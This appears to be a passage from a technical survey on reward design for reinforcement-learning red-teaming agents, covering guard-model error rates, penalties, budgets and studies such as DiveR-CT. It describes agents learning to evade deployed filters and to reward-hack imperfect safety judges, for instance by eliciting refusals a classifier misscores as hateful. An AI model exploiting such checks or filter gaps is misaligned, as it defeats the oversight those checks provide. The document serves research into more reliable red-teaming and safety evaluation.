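Designers can choose among several kinds of check, and each accepts a different set of prompts.

| Check | What it measures | Safe text it may reject | Unsafe text it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | whether the text contains a listed word | a question about how to kill weeds | a harmful request in everyday vocabulary |
| Toxicity score | how rude or hateful the text sounds | a question about why a certain insult hurts | a polite request for dangerous help |
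| Prediction of a filter's decision | whether a particular service would let the text through | whatever that service blocks too eagerly | whatever that service fails to block |
| Judgment of intent | what the sender probably wants | a novelist's question about poisons | a harmful request that doesn't reveal its purpose |

A toxicity classifier could judge tone perfectly and still accept a polite request for dangerous help. The request isn't toxic, so this is correct by the developers' standard, but a red-teaming project that wants harmless prompts would count it as a miss. Training the classifier on more examples of toxic language won't fix this. A published miss rate is measured against the developers' own labels, so the rate can be much higher for a project that allows a different set of prompts.

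Judging intent is the best fit for a study of ordinary users, but intent is also the hardest criterion to define. The text rarely identifies the sender, so the judge's verdict is a guess that depends on its instructions.

The choice matters most when the check is the target's own deployed filter. Let a(x) be 1 if the filter lets prompt x through and 0 if it blocks it. The reward is then

R(x, y) = a(x) · s(x, y)

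The formula is the same as before, but it now rewards the agent most for evading the filter with prompts that still cause harm. Ma and colleagues use a check of this kind in their commercial tests. On open models, they call the share of prompts that pass moderation the "bypass rate". *ART* describes prompts that pass its detectors as safe. Both terms refer to the same kind of measurement, which doesn't establish whether the prompts are harmless.

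A company may have good reasons to reward prompts that evade its filter, since it needs to know what its whole service lets through. It should then store the results as attack data rather than as harmless prompts. A team that wants to find accidents needs a check that is separate from the deployed filter, though it can also record the filter's decision on each prompt. A search for over-refusal needs a separate check too, because if it used the deployed filter, it could never report a harmless prompt that the filter wrongly blocks.

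### How often guard models are wrong

Many projects use a guard model as the check, which is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. PolyGuard-8B, the best at classifying prompts, missed 9.58% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe ones.

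Most of the other classifiers were skewed toward one type of error. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 had much higher false-alarm rates than miss rates, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had considerably higher miss rates than false-alarm rates. Because Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 err in opposite directions, a team that upgrades its check may get quite different prompts from its search.

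Larger guard models weren't reliably better. Wu, Chen and colleagues score each model by F1, which falls when a model misses unsafe prompts or flags safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard scored 88.24% with 0.6 billion parameters and 88.27% with 8 billion, while Llama Guard 4 scored 66.52% with 12 billion. A gated search has to run the check on every prompt, so using a small model can save a lot of compute.

These figures depend on the test's labels and prompts. Three language models set the labels by majority vote, and they may make some of the same mistakes as the guards. The unsafe prompts came from a collection that uses ten attack strategies, and the safe ones came from real chatbot conversations. The test probably contains few harmless prompts that look dangerous, the kind that a search for over-refusal produces.

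False alarms are much more common on harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of prompts on average across seven ordinary benchmarks, with no false alarms on programming and school mathematics and between about 3% and 6% on general instructions. *Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two papers tested different classifiers and the developers of a competing guard model took the *Exstill* measurements. Some of the flags may also be correct, since EVOREFUSE's annotators considered 6% of PHTest unsafe and another 8% debatable. Even so, the check in a search for over-refusal is likely to discard far more good prompts than a test on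 ordinary text would suggest.

Miss rates vary even more. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats a model's own refusals as a detector of harmful prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, the refusals caught 64.8% of harmful prompts with one kind of phrasing and 4.7% with another.

The style of a text can have a similar effect on judges that read answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 answers that people had labeled, half of them harmful. The judges missed 2% to 50% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10% to 22% of the harmless ones. A language model then rewrote the answers in other styles, and new human labels agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time. One change of style raised one judge's miss rate from 12% to 36%, another's from 50% to 70%, and the best judge's from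 2% to 12%.

With only 50 harmful answers, each one changes the miss rate by 2 percentage points, so the lowest rates are uncertain. A judge with a true miss rate of 8% would still have about an 8% chance of missing at most one of the 50. More importantly, any miss rate is an average over one collection of texts, and it may not hold for the texts a red-teaming agent writes.

### How selection concentrates the misses

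Even a fixed miss rate can produce a surprisingly unsafe dataset, because the search keeps only the prompts that made the target fail. Five quantities determine how unsafe it is:

- u is the share of the agent's prompts that are unsafe.
- m is the miss rate, the share of unsafe prompts that the check accepts.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe prompts that the check rejects.
- h_u is the share of accepted unsafe prompts that make the target fail.
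- h_s is the share of accepted safe prompts that make the target fail.

Out of all the agent's prompts, a share u·m are unsafe and pass the check, and u·m·h_u also make the target fail. In the same way, (1 − u)(1 − f)·h_s are safe, pass the check and make the target fail. Dividing the unsafe successes by all successes gives

P(unsafe | scores) = u·m·h_u / [u·m·h_u + (1 − u)(1 − f)·h_s]

Suppose u is 10%, m is 5%, f is 3%, h_u is 60% and h_s is 1%. These values are invented, but a target that usually responds harmlessly to safe prompts and often responds harmfully to unsafe ones would produce similar values. An agent that writes 10,000 prompts then gets the following results.

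| Stage | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Accepted by the check | 50 | 8,730 | 0.6% |
| Target fails | 30 | 87 | 26% |

In the middle row, only about one accepted prompt in 176 is unsafe. But among the prompts that earn a reward, which the team would store and train on, about one in four is unsafe, more than the 10% the agent started with.

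Writing the formula as odds explains why:

unsafe : safe = u/(1 − u) × m/(1 − f) × h_u/h_s

The check divides the odds that a prompt is unsafe by about 19, but keeping only the successes multiplies them by 60. The check's miss rate would have to be at most (1 − f)·h_s/h_u, or about 1.6%, for the share of unsafe prompts to be no higher among the successes than among all the agent's prompts. The check still helps a lot, since 87% of the successes would be unsafe without it. With a check that had PolyGuard's error rates from the *TRACE* test, 41% of the successes would be unsafe.

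The ratio h_u/h_s varies widely between projects. In the FGPI team's comparison of image searches, 84% of FLIRT's unsafe prompts and 58% of its safe ones produced an unsafe image, a ratio of only 1.4. With that ratio and the same u, m and f, fewer than 1% of the successes would be unsafe. Leakage is therefore a serious problem mainly when safe prompts rarely work.

The problem gets worse as the target improves. Suppose developers fix most of the accidents, so that h_s falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the target still responds harmfully to 60% of the unsafe prompts that pass. The unsafe share of the successes then rises from 26% to 77%, although the check hasn't changed. Searches for over-refusal have a similar problem from the start, because a well-trained model refuses nearly every harmful request and few harmless ones.

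The formula also works if h_u and h_s are averages of graded harm scores instead of success rates. It then gives the share of the agent's total reward that comes from misses. This figure is more useful during training because it shows which behavior the reward encourages.

### How the agent learns where the misses are

So far, u and m have been constants, which is reasonable for a search that draws prompts from a fixed model, but training changes both. An unsafe prompt that the classifier misses earns the full reward for its harm score, so the agent becomes more likely to write similar prompts, and the classifier is likely to miss those too.

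The four prompts in the GRPO example show how strong the effect can be. Prompt A was unsafe and had the highest harm score, 0.9. If the check misses it, the rewards become 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. A's advantage rises from −0.73 to 1.47, while the advantage of B, the best safe prompt, drops from 1.70 to 0.35. Training then pushes the agent towards A about four times as hard as towards B.

Suppose that after some training, half of the agent's prompts are unsafe and the check misses 20% of them. With the other values unchanged, 93% of the successes would be unsafe. The team would be encouraged to see the reported success rate rise from 1.2% to 6.5% of all prompts, but the rate of safe successes would have fallen from 0.87% to 0.49%. The team can't tell from a rising reward alone whether the agent has become better at finding safe prompts that succeed or unsafe prompts that the check misses.

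A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. The earlier starting model writes 50% unsafe prompts, 49% safe prompts that have no effect and 1% safe prompts that score 0.5. With a perfect check and β = 0.1, the best policy writes successful safe prompts 60% of the time. If the check instead misses one in 500 unsafe prompts, and each of those scores 0.9, the missed prompts make up only 0.1% of the starting model's output. But their weight grows by a factor of exp(0.9/0.1), or about 8,100, while the weight of successful safe prompts grows by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The best policy then writes unsafe prompts that the check misses 77% of the time and successful safe prompts 14% of the time.

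Lowering β, which helped when the check was perfect, now makes things worse. At β = 0.05, about 0.2% of the best policy's prompts are unsafe with a perfect check, while 99.7% are misses with the imperfect one. This result assumes that misses score higher than safe prompts. If they scored the same, the penalty would preserve the starting model's ratio of one miss to ten safe successes.

A classifier's errors also don't average out over a long run as random noise would. If it gives the same text the same verdict each time, an unsafe prompt that it wrongly accepts will pass whenever the agent repeats it, and a safe prompt that it wrongly rejects will always fail. The agent gets no reward for these rejected safe prompts, so it learns to avoid whole subjects or kinds of wording, and the team may conclude that the target has no weaknesses there.

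### What happens when the judge of the answer is wrong

The harm score s usually comes from a classifier too, and researchers have documented its errors in more detail than those of the prompt check. Reward hacking exploits opposite errors in the two classifiers. The agent gains reward when the prompt check labels unsafe text safe, and when the harm classifier labels a harmless answer harmful.

In one experiment in their 2024 study of diverse attacks, Lee and colleagues scored the target's answers with a small hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, instead of Llama Guard. The agent learned to write prompts that the target, a safety-trained Llama 2, refused to answer, but the classifier scored the refusals as hateful. In the four examples printed in the paper, the refusals scored between 0.72 and 0.96 on the hate-speech classifier and 0.02 or less on Llama Guard.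 The hate-speech scores were probably high because the refusals repeat the request's alarming words, but the paper doesn't test this.

The same thing happened with two other training methods, so it wasn't specific to the team's own algorithm. Lee and colleagues call it reward hacking and say that using Llama Guard mitigated it. They don't report how often it occurred with either classifier. They also used Llama Guard both to train the agent and to measure its success against targets with safety training, so we can't tell from their main results whether the agent had learned to exploit Llama Guard too. They acknowledge that the classifier limits the method's performance. The mechanism doesn't depend on the age of the classifiers, both of which are now old.

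*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a larger audit, measured how much judges' errors can distort reported results. It ran five kinds of attack on four open models and used an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, to pick out the answers that looked harmful. People then labeled 6,642 of these answers and, by the paper's counts, considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but it also reports fewer answers at higher harm ratings, which fits the lower figure.

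The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection of the labeled answers, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They may still be useful on ordinary text, because the test left out all the answers that StrongREJECT had rated harmless, and most of those are refusals, which are easy to judge. But the selection resembles red-teaming, where a program also keeps the answers that a judge has scored highly.

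Some attacks benefited from judge errors simply by making many attempts. Best-of-N doesn't involve any learning. It tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false successes. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for judge errors and the lowest afterwards.

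They also tracked attacks over the course of optimization, including one that uses a judge's feedback directly. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, and the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. This is evidence that more optimization often failed to produce more harm, rather than a clear case of an agent steadily learning to fool its judge.

Errors by the judge and the check can compound. If 74% of a team's reported successes have safe prompts and 50% of the answers to those prompts are actually harmful, only 37% of the reported successes are the accidents the team was looking for.

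### Separate judges and combined checks

The simplest safeguard is to evaluate the results with a different classifier from the one used in the reward. Prompts from an agent that has learned to exploit one classifier's errors will often fail another, so a widening gap between the two pass rates during training is a warning sign. Ma and colleagues describe their success criterion as independent of the judge that guides the search. This is true for the text, where OpenAI's moderation service makes the final decision, but not for the results in which Gemma 3, the search judge, also evaluates the images.

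A separate judge only reveals the problem, because the agent still learns from the original reward. If the team repeatedly picks the training run that scores best under the separate judge, it also starts to select for that judge's errors, though more slowly.

Designers can put several checks in the reward and require a prompt to pass all of them. To score attacks meant to elicit unsafe answers, Beutel and colleagues average the outputs of two judges, a language model that checks whether the answer met the particular goal and a general moderation model. An average suits a graded harm score, but a gate needs the product of the verdicts, so that one rejection is enough to fail the prompt, as in *ART*'s filter for its training data.

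The benefit depends on whether the checks miss different prompts. The table uses the original values for u, h_u and h_s, with invented error rates for each option.

| Check | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Unsafe share of successes | Safe successes per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 3% | 26% | 87 |
| Two checks with independent errors | 0.25% | 5.9% | 2% | 85 |
| Two checks with overlapping misses | 2% | 5.9% | 12% | 85 |
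| Original with a stricter threshold | 1% | 20% | 8% | 72 |

In the row with overlapping misses, the second check also misses 40% of the unsafe prompts that get past the first. Safety judges do seem to share errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected the answers that every judge but one had labeled wrongly, and tested the remaining judge on them. If the judges' errors were independent, the remaining judge would be about as accurate on these answers as on the full set. Instead, one judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and another's from 54% to 17%. On some subjects the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

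Those judges evaluate answers rather than prompts, but guard models for prompts could easily overlap in the same way, because their developers often use similar data and definitions of harm. Combining different kinds of check, such as a toxicity score and a language model that judges intent, should therefore help more than combining two guard models from the same family, but each additional check adds its own false alarms.

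### Stricter thresholds

If the classifier outputs a probability, the designers can reject prompts with even a low probability of being unsafe. In the table, this cuts the unsafe share from 26% to 8% but loses 15 of the 87 safe successes. The loss may be larger in practice, because the extra false alarms will mostly fall on safe prompts that look a little dangerous, and those may be the ones most likely to make the target fail.

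Better classifiers can ease this trade-off. The guard model that *Exstill* reports on flagged 9.8% of PHTest, less than half the rate of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version, and scored within one F1 point of that version on each of four measures of harm detection. The model's own developers reported this result, but it suggests that a classifier can avoid many false alarms and still catch harmful prompts.

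A stricter threshold helps only if the classifier tends to rate unsafe text as more dangerous than safe text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a judge gives a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one. One judge's values ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks on a Llama model, where 0.5 is chance. With a classifier like that, no threshold would separate unsafe text from safe text well. A team can't rule this out by testing the classifier on ordinary text, because the problem arises on text that a search has selected.

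Designers can also restrict the search to subjects that the check handles well. The audit kept the 41 of its 100 test requests that judges labeled most accurately, but this raised the judges' average accuracy to only 70%. A team that did the same would also learn nothing about the subjects it had dropped.

### Retraining on the misses

A team can use every miss it finds as a training example for the next version of the check. Some evidence suggests that a classifier can learn a lot from a red-teaming agent's output. CrossGuard, for example, let through far fewer handwritten attacks when Zhang and colleagues trained it with ImpForge's data.

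But nobody in that study trained the agent again to find the new classifier's weaknesses. In a gated search, the agent would keep learning, and its reward would lead it to whatever misses remained. One round of retraining therefore makes the check better at catching the old misses, but the team needs to train the agent again to learn how easily it can find new ones.

Retraining can also make false alarms more common. If the new examples are all unsafe and all mention medicines, the classifier may learn to reject every prompt about medicines. The team can reduce this risk by adding harmless prompts on the same subjects to the training data. After each update, the team should also run the new check on its stored prompts, since some that passed the old check will now fail.

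People have to decide which prompts were missed, because if the old check labels the new training data, it passes on its errors.

### Which prompts people should check

Human review is the only remedy here that doesn't rely on another classifier, but it is slow, so which prompts people review matters. Labeling a random sample of the prompts that passed the check can easily miss the unsafe ones. In the original example, 0.6% of the prompts that passed are unsafe, so a sample of 100 would contain none more than half the time. The team would then probably conclude that the check works.

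If it labeled 20 of the successful prompts instead, it would find at least one unsafe prompt 99.7% of the time. Reviewers should start with the highest-scoring prompts, because those influence training the most. If unsafe prompts draw worse answers, those prompts are also the most likely to be unsafe ones that the classifier missed.

The team also needs a random sample of successes to estimate what share of all successes are unsafe, since the top scores alone would probably overstate the problem. It can then use that estimate to correct its reported success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does this for answers by multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. For prompts, if the reported rate is 1.17% and people consider 74% of the successful prompts safe, the same calculation gives a corrected rate of 0.87%. The paper also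 recommends collecting several apparent successes for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first, because a single one is weak evidence that the target failed.

The correction applies only to the agent that produced the sample. As the agent keeps training, the share of misses can rise, so the team has to repeat the review periodically.

People also make mistakes and disagree. The audit's outside labelers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and the researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful. Judging whether a prompt is innocent may be harder, and Ma and colleagues' annotators often disagreed when judging a prompt and an image together. A team should therefore write down what its allowed set includes before labeling starts.

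To measure false alarms, people have to label some of the rejected prompts, because a review of successes leaves out the prompts the check wrongly rejected. If the program saves money by not sending rejected prompts to the target, the team also won't know which of them would have worked. It would have to run the target on a small random sample of them to estimate how many real accidents the check has rejected.

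## When does a penalty or a budget work better than a hard gate?

A hard gate suits an agent that regularly writes safe prompts that make the target fail. An agent that rarely does so gets a reward of zero almost every time, and it may learn faster with a penalty or a budget. But these softer rewards also reinforce some unsafe prompts, so a team that uses either needs a strict filter to keep those prompts out of its data.

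### How often a group teaches nothing

Let p be the probability that a prompt earns a positive reward, meaning it passes the check and gets a harm score above zero. If the prompts in a group of eight are independent, all eight earn zero reward with probability (1 − p)^8, in which case the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

| Probability p that a prompt scores | All-zero groups of 8 | All-zero groups of 64 |
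|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

At p = 1%, only about 8 of every 100 groups of eight change the agent. Larger groups look better in the table, but they don't reduce the number of prompts needed for learning, because 800 prompts contain about eight successes however the program groups them.

Even when a group's rewards differ, they give the agent only a crude signal. If one prompt in a group of eight scores, its advantage is about 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, regardless of why they scored zero. If the check requires a 90% probability of safety, a prompt rated 88% and one rated 2% both get zero, so the agent can't learn that the first needed only a small change.

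Before softening the gate, a team should find out why the agent is getting zero rewards. Almost 88% of *ART*'s prompts passed its text detectors, and at that rate a group of eight prompts would practically never all fail. If an agent with a similar pass rate still gets mostly zeros, its safe prompts are not eliciting harmful output from the target. A softer gate would then mainly add rewards for unsafe prompts, and a more finely graded harm score or an easier target would help more.

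### Three ways to soften the gate

The simplest alternative to a hard gate is to subtract a fixed penalty when a prompt fails the safety check, which favors safe text even before a safe attack has worked. But the penalty needs the large weight worked out earlier, and it is the same whether a prompt fails the check narrowly or badly.

Using the check's probability instead of its verdict distinguishes between prompts that all fail the gate. Take four prompts with the same harm score of 0.5 that the check rates 85%, 60%, 30% and 2% likely to be safe. With a 90% threshold, all four earn zero. Multiplying the harm score by the probability gives rewards of 0.425, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.01, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.31, 0.50, −0.46 and −1.35, so the agent learns to move towards safer text even though every prompt failed.

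The drawback is that a prompt with a 60% probability and a harm score of 0.9 earns a higher reward than one with 95% and 0.5. Squaring the probabilities reverses that order, giving rewards of 0.324 and 0.451, and higher powers bring the reward closer to a hard gate.

Multiplying the reward by the classifier's probability that a prompt is safe also gives the agent a reason to keep raising that probability after the prompt passes. Moving a prompt from 92% to 99% raises its reward by about 8%, even if the target's answer is no worse. The agent therefore has an incentive to write whatever text the classifier scores highest, including unsafe text that it wrongly scores as safe. Designers could remove that incentive with a factor that rises with the probability up to the threshold and stays at 1 above it.

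Softening the gate this way also means that the product is no longer zero for a rejected prompt, so the target has to answer it. The team then has to pay for that answer and deal with any harmful output.

A third option is to keep the hard gate but tighten its threshold during training. Suppose 40% of an agent's prompts pass at a threshold of 50%, only 5% pass at 90%, and a fifth of the passing prompts in each case get a harm score above zero. Then 51% of groups of eight prompts would provide no signal at the 50% threshold, compared with 92% at the 90% threshold. The team could start at 50% and raise the threshold only when enough recent prompts would pass the next one.

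While the threshold is still loose, the agent may settle on a kind of prompt that can't pass the final threshold, and then have to unlearn it. The studies below all keep their thresholds fixed, so they don't show whether tightening the threshold works better than the alternatives.

### How a Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty

Designers who choose a penalty have to guess what it will achieve. Constrained optimization lets them state the result instead, for example that at most 5% of the agent's prompts may be unsafe:

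maximise the average of s, subject to: average of u ≤ ε

Here s is the harm score, u is 1 if the check rejects the prompt and 0 if it accepts it, and ε is the budget. During training, the agent's reward is s − λ·u. The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty that the program adjusts as training goes on:

λ ← λ + η · (û − ε), kept between 0 and a maximum

The measured share of rejected prompts is û, and η sets the size of each adjustment. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, uses this rule with η = 0.5 and a maximum of 10, and replaces û with a moving average so that one unusual batch has less effect. For a red-teaming agent, each round would go as follows:

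1. The agent writes a batch of prompts, and the check labels them.
2. The target answers, and the judge scores the answers.
3. The program calculates s − λ·u for each prompt and updates the agent.
4. The program raises λ if the share of rejected prompts was over budget and lowers it if the share was under.

The table follows λ through five batches with invented shares, a budget of 5%, η = 0.5 and no moving average.

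| Batch | Rejected prompts | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | 45% | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 35% | +0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 15% | +0.05 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 5% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1% | −0.02 | 0.88 |

In this example λ levels off below 1. An unsafe prompt with a harm score of 1 still earns a reward of 0.12, more than a safe prompt that has no effect on the target. If unsafe prompts draw more harmful answers, the agent can gain by using its whole budget, so under a 5% limit, roughly 5% of its prompts may be unsafe.

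Zheng and colleagues report that a badly chosen η also makes the multiplier λ oscillate severely and destabilises training. Their alternative depends only on whether the limit has been exceeded, moving λ towards 1 if it has and towards 0 if it hasn't. This was steadier in their tests on gibberish. For prompt safety, though, λ would stay below 1 and so could never fully cancel the highest harm scores.

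GRPO can also cancel out the multiplier. Han trains a model to refuse harmful requests, with a reward that falls as the model's answers become more harmful. On a harmful request, the multiplier therefore scales up differences that are already in the reward. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which has grown by the same factor.

A red-teaming agent would have this problem only in some groups, because its harm score and its safety penalty measure different things. If the target resists every prompt in a group, the rewards are all either 0 or −λ, and because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are practically the same whether λ is 0.1 or 10. Han tests two remedies, either skipping this division or standardising each objective separately before applying the multiplier.

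### What a budget permits

A budget limits the average rate of unsafe prompts. If an agent writes 10,000 prompts, a budget of 5% permits 500 unsafe ones, and all 500 could be about the same subject.

The agent's successful prompts can be unsafe much more often than its prompts overall. With the invented rates from the previous section, 60% of unsafe prompts and 1% of safe ones make the target fail. An agent that exactly met its budget would then have 300 unsafe successes and 95 safe ones, so 76% of its successes would be unsafe.

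The budget also applies to the share that the check reports, which can differ from the true share. Han shows that if a scorer's average is too high by b, a multiplier that settles between its limits holds the true rate at ε − b. For a check with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the reported share is

û = u_true · (1 − m) + (1 − u_true) · f

If the check misses 5% of unsafe prompts and flags 3% of safe ones, then when it flags 5% of all prompts, only about 2.2% are really unsafe. With PolyGuard's false-alarm rate of 9.11%, the check would flag more than 5% even if every prompt were safe. The multiplier would then rise to its maximum unless the agent learned to avoid the false alarms.

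An agent that finds the check's weaknesses causes the opposite error, an undercount of unsafe prompts. If the miss rate rose to 90% and false alarms stayed at 3%, the check would still flag only 5% of prompts when 29% were unsafe, and the multiplier wouldn't change. A budget therefore needs regular human labels as much as a gate does.

### Constraints in red teaming

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains red-teaming agents with two constraints, enforced by Lagrange multipliers. One requires the target's answers to reach a certain average toxicity, which keeps the attacks successful, and the other limits gibberish in the prompts. Neither requires the prompts to be safe, so the agent is free to write openly hateful ones, and several of the paper's printed examples are hateful.

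The constraint on toxicity replaces the usual reward for making answers as toxic as possible. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attack scoring 0.96 for toxicity is hardly more useful than one scoring 0.83, so the agent should focus on variety once the answers are toxic enough.

The researchers compared DiveR-CT with Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven method, which gives harm, novelty and readability fixed weights. More successful agents tend to write less varied prompts, so they compared the two methods at three matched levels of attack success. At the highest level, the curiosity-driven method's default weight and DiveR-CT's strictest threshold already gave similar success rates. At the other two, they tuned the curiosity-driven method's harm weight to get a match. Both agent and target were versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the table gives averages over three runs.

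| Method | Attack success rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning, average distance | Variety of meaning, Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven, harm weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, required toxicity 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven, harm weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, required toxicity 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
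| Curiosity-driven, harm weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, required toxicity 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

Higher numbers mean more variety, and the Vendi score estimates the effective number of different prompts in a sample. DiveR-CT scored higher on every measure at every level. Its gain in variety of wording is large only at the highest success rate. Its gains in average distance are small compared with the variation between runs, but the Vendi scores differ more clearly.

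DiveR-CT's gain in diversity comes partly from its different novelty bonus, which compares each new prompt with its 16 nearest predecessors instead of with all earlier prompts. When Zhao and colleagues gave the curiosity-driven method this bonus, its Vendi score rose from 0.083 to 0.102, at a success rate of 48.1%. That is about two-fifths of the way to DiveR-CT's 0.128, so the constraints probably account for much of the rest.

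Zheng and colleagues reimplemented both methods on shared code and also found that DiveR-CT did better. They constrained only gibberish and rewarded toxicity in the usual way. Their comparison has the same weakness, because the two methods still used different novelty bonuses.

The experiments support budgets more strongly as a way to control the result. Required toxicities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 led to success rates of 87%, 69% and 49%. A harm weight of 0.4 gave 69% with the original novelty bonus but 48% with the new one. At its default weight, the curiosity-driven method also succeeded much less often against Llama 2 and Llama 3 than against GPT-2. A team that uses a fixed weight may have to retune it whenever the target or another part of the reward changes.

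Zhao and colleagues also rescored the results with a toxicity classifier that wasn't used in training. DiveR-CT had higher success rates on this new classifier than methods with similar success rates on the training classifier. This fits their view that an agent is less likely to exploit a classifier's quirks if it gains nothing from pushing the average score past a threshold.

Their multipliers oscillated too, and the agents repeatedly went in and out of compliance. Zhao and colleagues consider this helpful, because they want varied data rather than a well-behaved agent, and each swing may lead the agent to new subjects. For the same reason, they see no need for every prompt to meet the constraints. That is sensible for gibberish, which a team can delete, but not for text that the team must never store.

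When they collected data to fine-tune the target, they did apply a hard rule, keeping only prompts whose answers had a toxicity score above 0.5. A project that wanted harmless prompts could also filter on the prompt's text at this step.

### Probabilities and budgets in safety training

Two papers from November 2026 test these alternatives on safety itself, but both train the defending model to refuse harmful requests, so any conclusion about red-teaming agents is an inference.

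In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding a model with a judge's probability and with its verdict. The judge, a commercial model called Jev, takes a request and an answer and returns the probability that the answer meaningfully helps someone cause harm. The first reward was 1 minus this probability. The second was 1 if the probability was below 50% and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B twice with each reward, using GRPO for 300 steps with 32 requests per step and eight answers to each request.

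| Model | HarmBench attack success, first run | HarmBench attack success, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Probability as reward | 4.0% | 15.3% |
| Binary verdict as reward | 16.3% | 16.7% |

The probability did far better than the binary verdict in the first run but barely better in the second, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The verdict may do worse partly because it leaves more groups without a training signal. In the training records for harmful requests, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of groups under the verdict and in 70% to 75% under the probability, so most groups had no signal under either.

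Lee, Moon and colleagues also used a separate guard model to track harmful answers that Jev confidently labelled safe. In their main run with the probability reward, these fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful requests. Their share fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. In the two runs with the binary reward, it rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

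That suggests the binary reward led to more harm that the judge missed, but people labeled answers only from the probability runs. Of the answers in those runs that the guard model had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, they considered only 13.3% harmful. The researchers also tested the binary version on only one model, and they tried nothing between a probability and a binary verdict.

Using a probability doesn't guarantee protection either. When the researchers used WildGuard's probability instead, confidently passed harm rose significantly in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%, as measured by a second reference judge.

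Han tested budgets on a 2-billion-parameter model that accepts pictures and text. The reward favored safe answers to harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones. One budget limited harmful help, another limited refusals of harmless requests, and each had its own multiplier. After 80 training steps, a separate language model judged the trained model's answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts that weren't in the training data.

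| Training, with Jev as the scorer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% |
| No budget | 12.2% |
| Harm budget of 20% | 12.0% |
| Harm budget of 10% | 7.6% |
| Harm budget of 5% | 6.5% |
| Fixed penalty of 2 | 8.1% |
| Fixed penalty of 1.42 | 12.0% |

Each row comes from a single run. Tighter budgets led to less harm, although training ended before the model had met the 5% budget. Over three runs, the 10% budget lowered the average from 11.0% to 7.5%, but it made almost no difference in one of them.

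A fixed penalty of the right size could do about as well as the 10% budget. Han tested two values from the budgeted run, the multiplier's peak of about 2 and its final value of 1.42. Only the peak value worked, and someone choosing a penalty in advance would have had no obvious way to know that. The same penalty of 2 did worse with another scorer.

A biased average can also make a budget counterproductive. That other scorer, a small open model, overestimated the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18%, when the true rate was 2%. Because the refusal budget was 10%, the multiplier penalizing refusals kept rising even though refusals were already rare, which worked against the harm budget.

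Han corrected the bias by using a few hundred labelled answers to convert the scorer's probabilities into realistic rates. He applied the correction only to the penalty and the budget, and kept the raw probabilities in the main reward because they rank similar answers more finely. Together with a form of GRPO that preserves the multiplier, the corrected budget cut harmful answers to 4.8% over three runs, from 8.9% with standard GRPO and no budget. The uncorrected budget gave 7.6%. Adding the corrected budget to standard GRPO didn't reduce harmful answers, which were at 10.2%. The best version refused 4% of 100 harmless test requests, compared with 1.3% for standard GRPO.

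Both papers support keeping small differences between outputs in the reward. This might help an attacker even more than a defender at the start of training, because an attacker whose group's rewards are all zero has yet to succeed, whereas a defender's group probably gets identical rewards mostly because all its answers are already safe.

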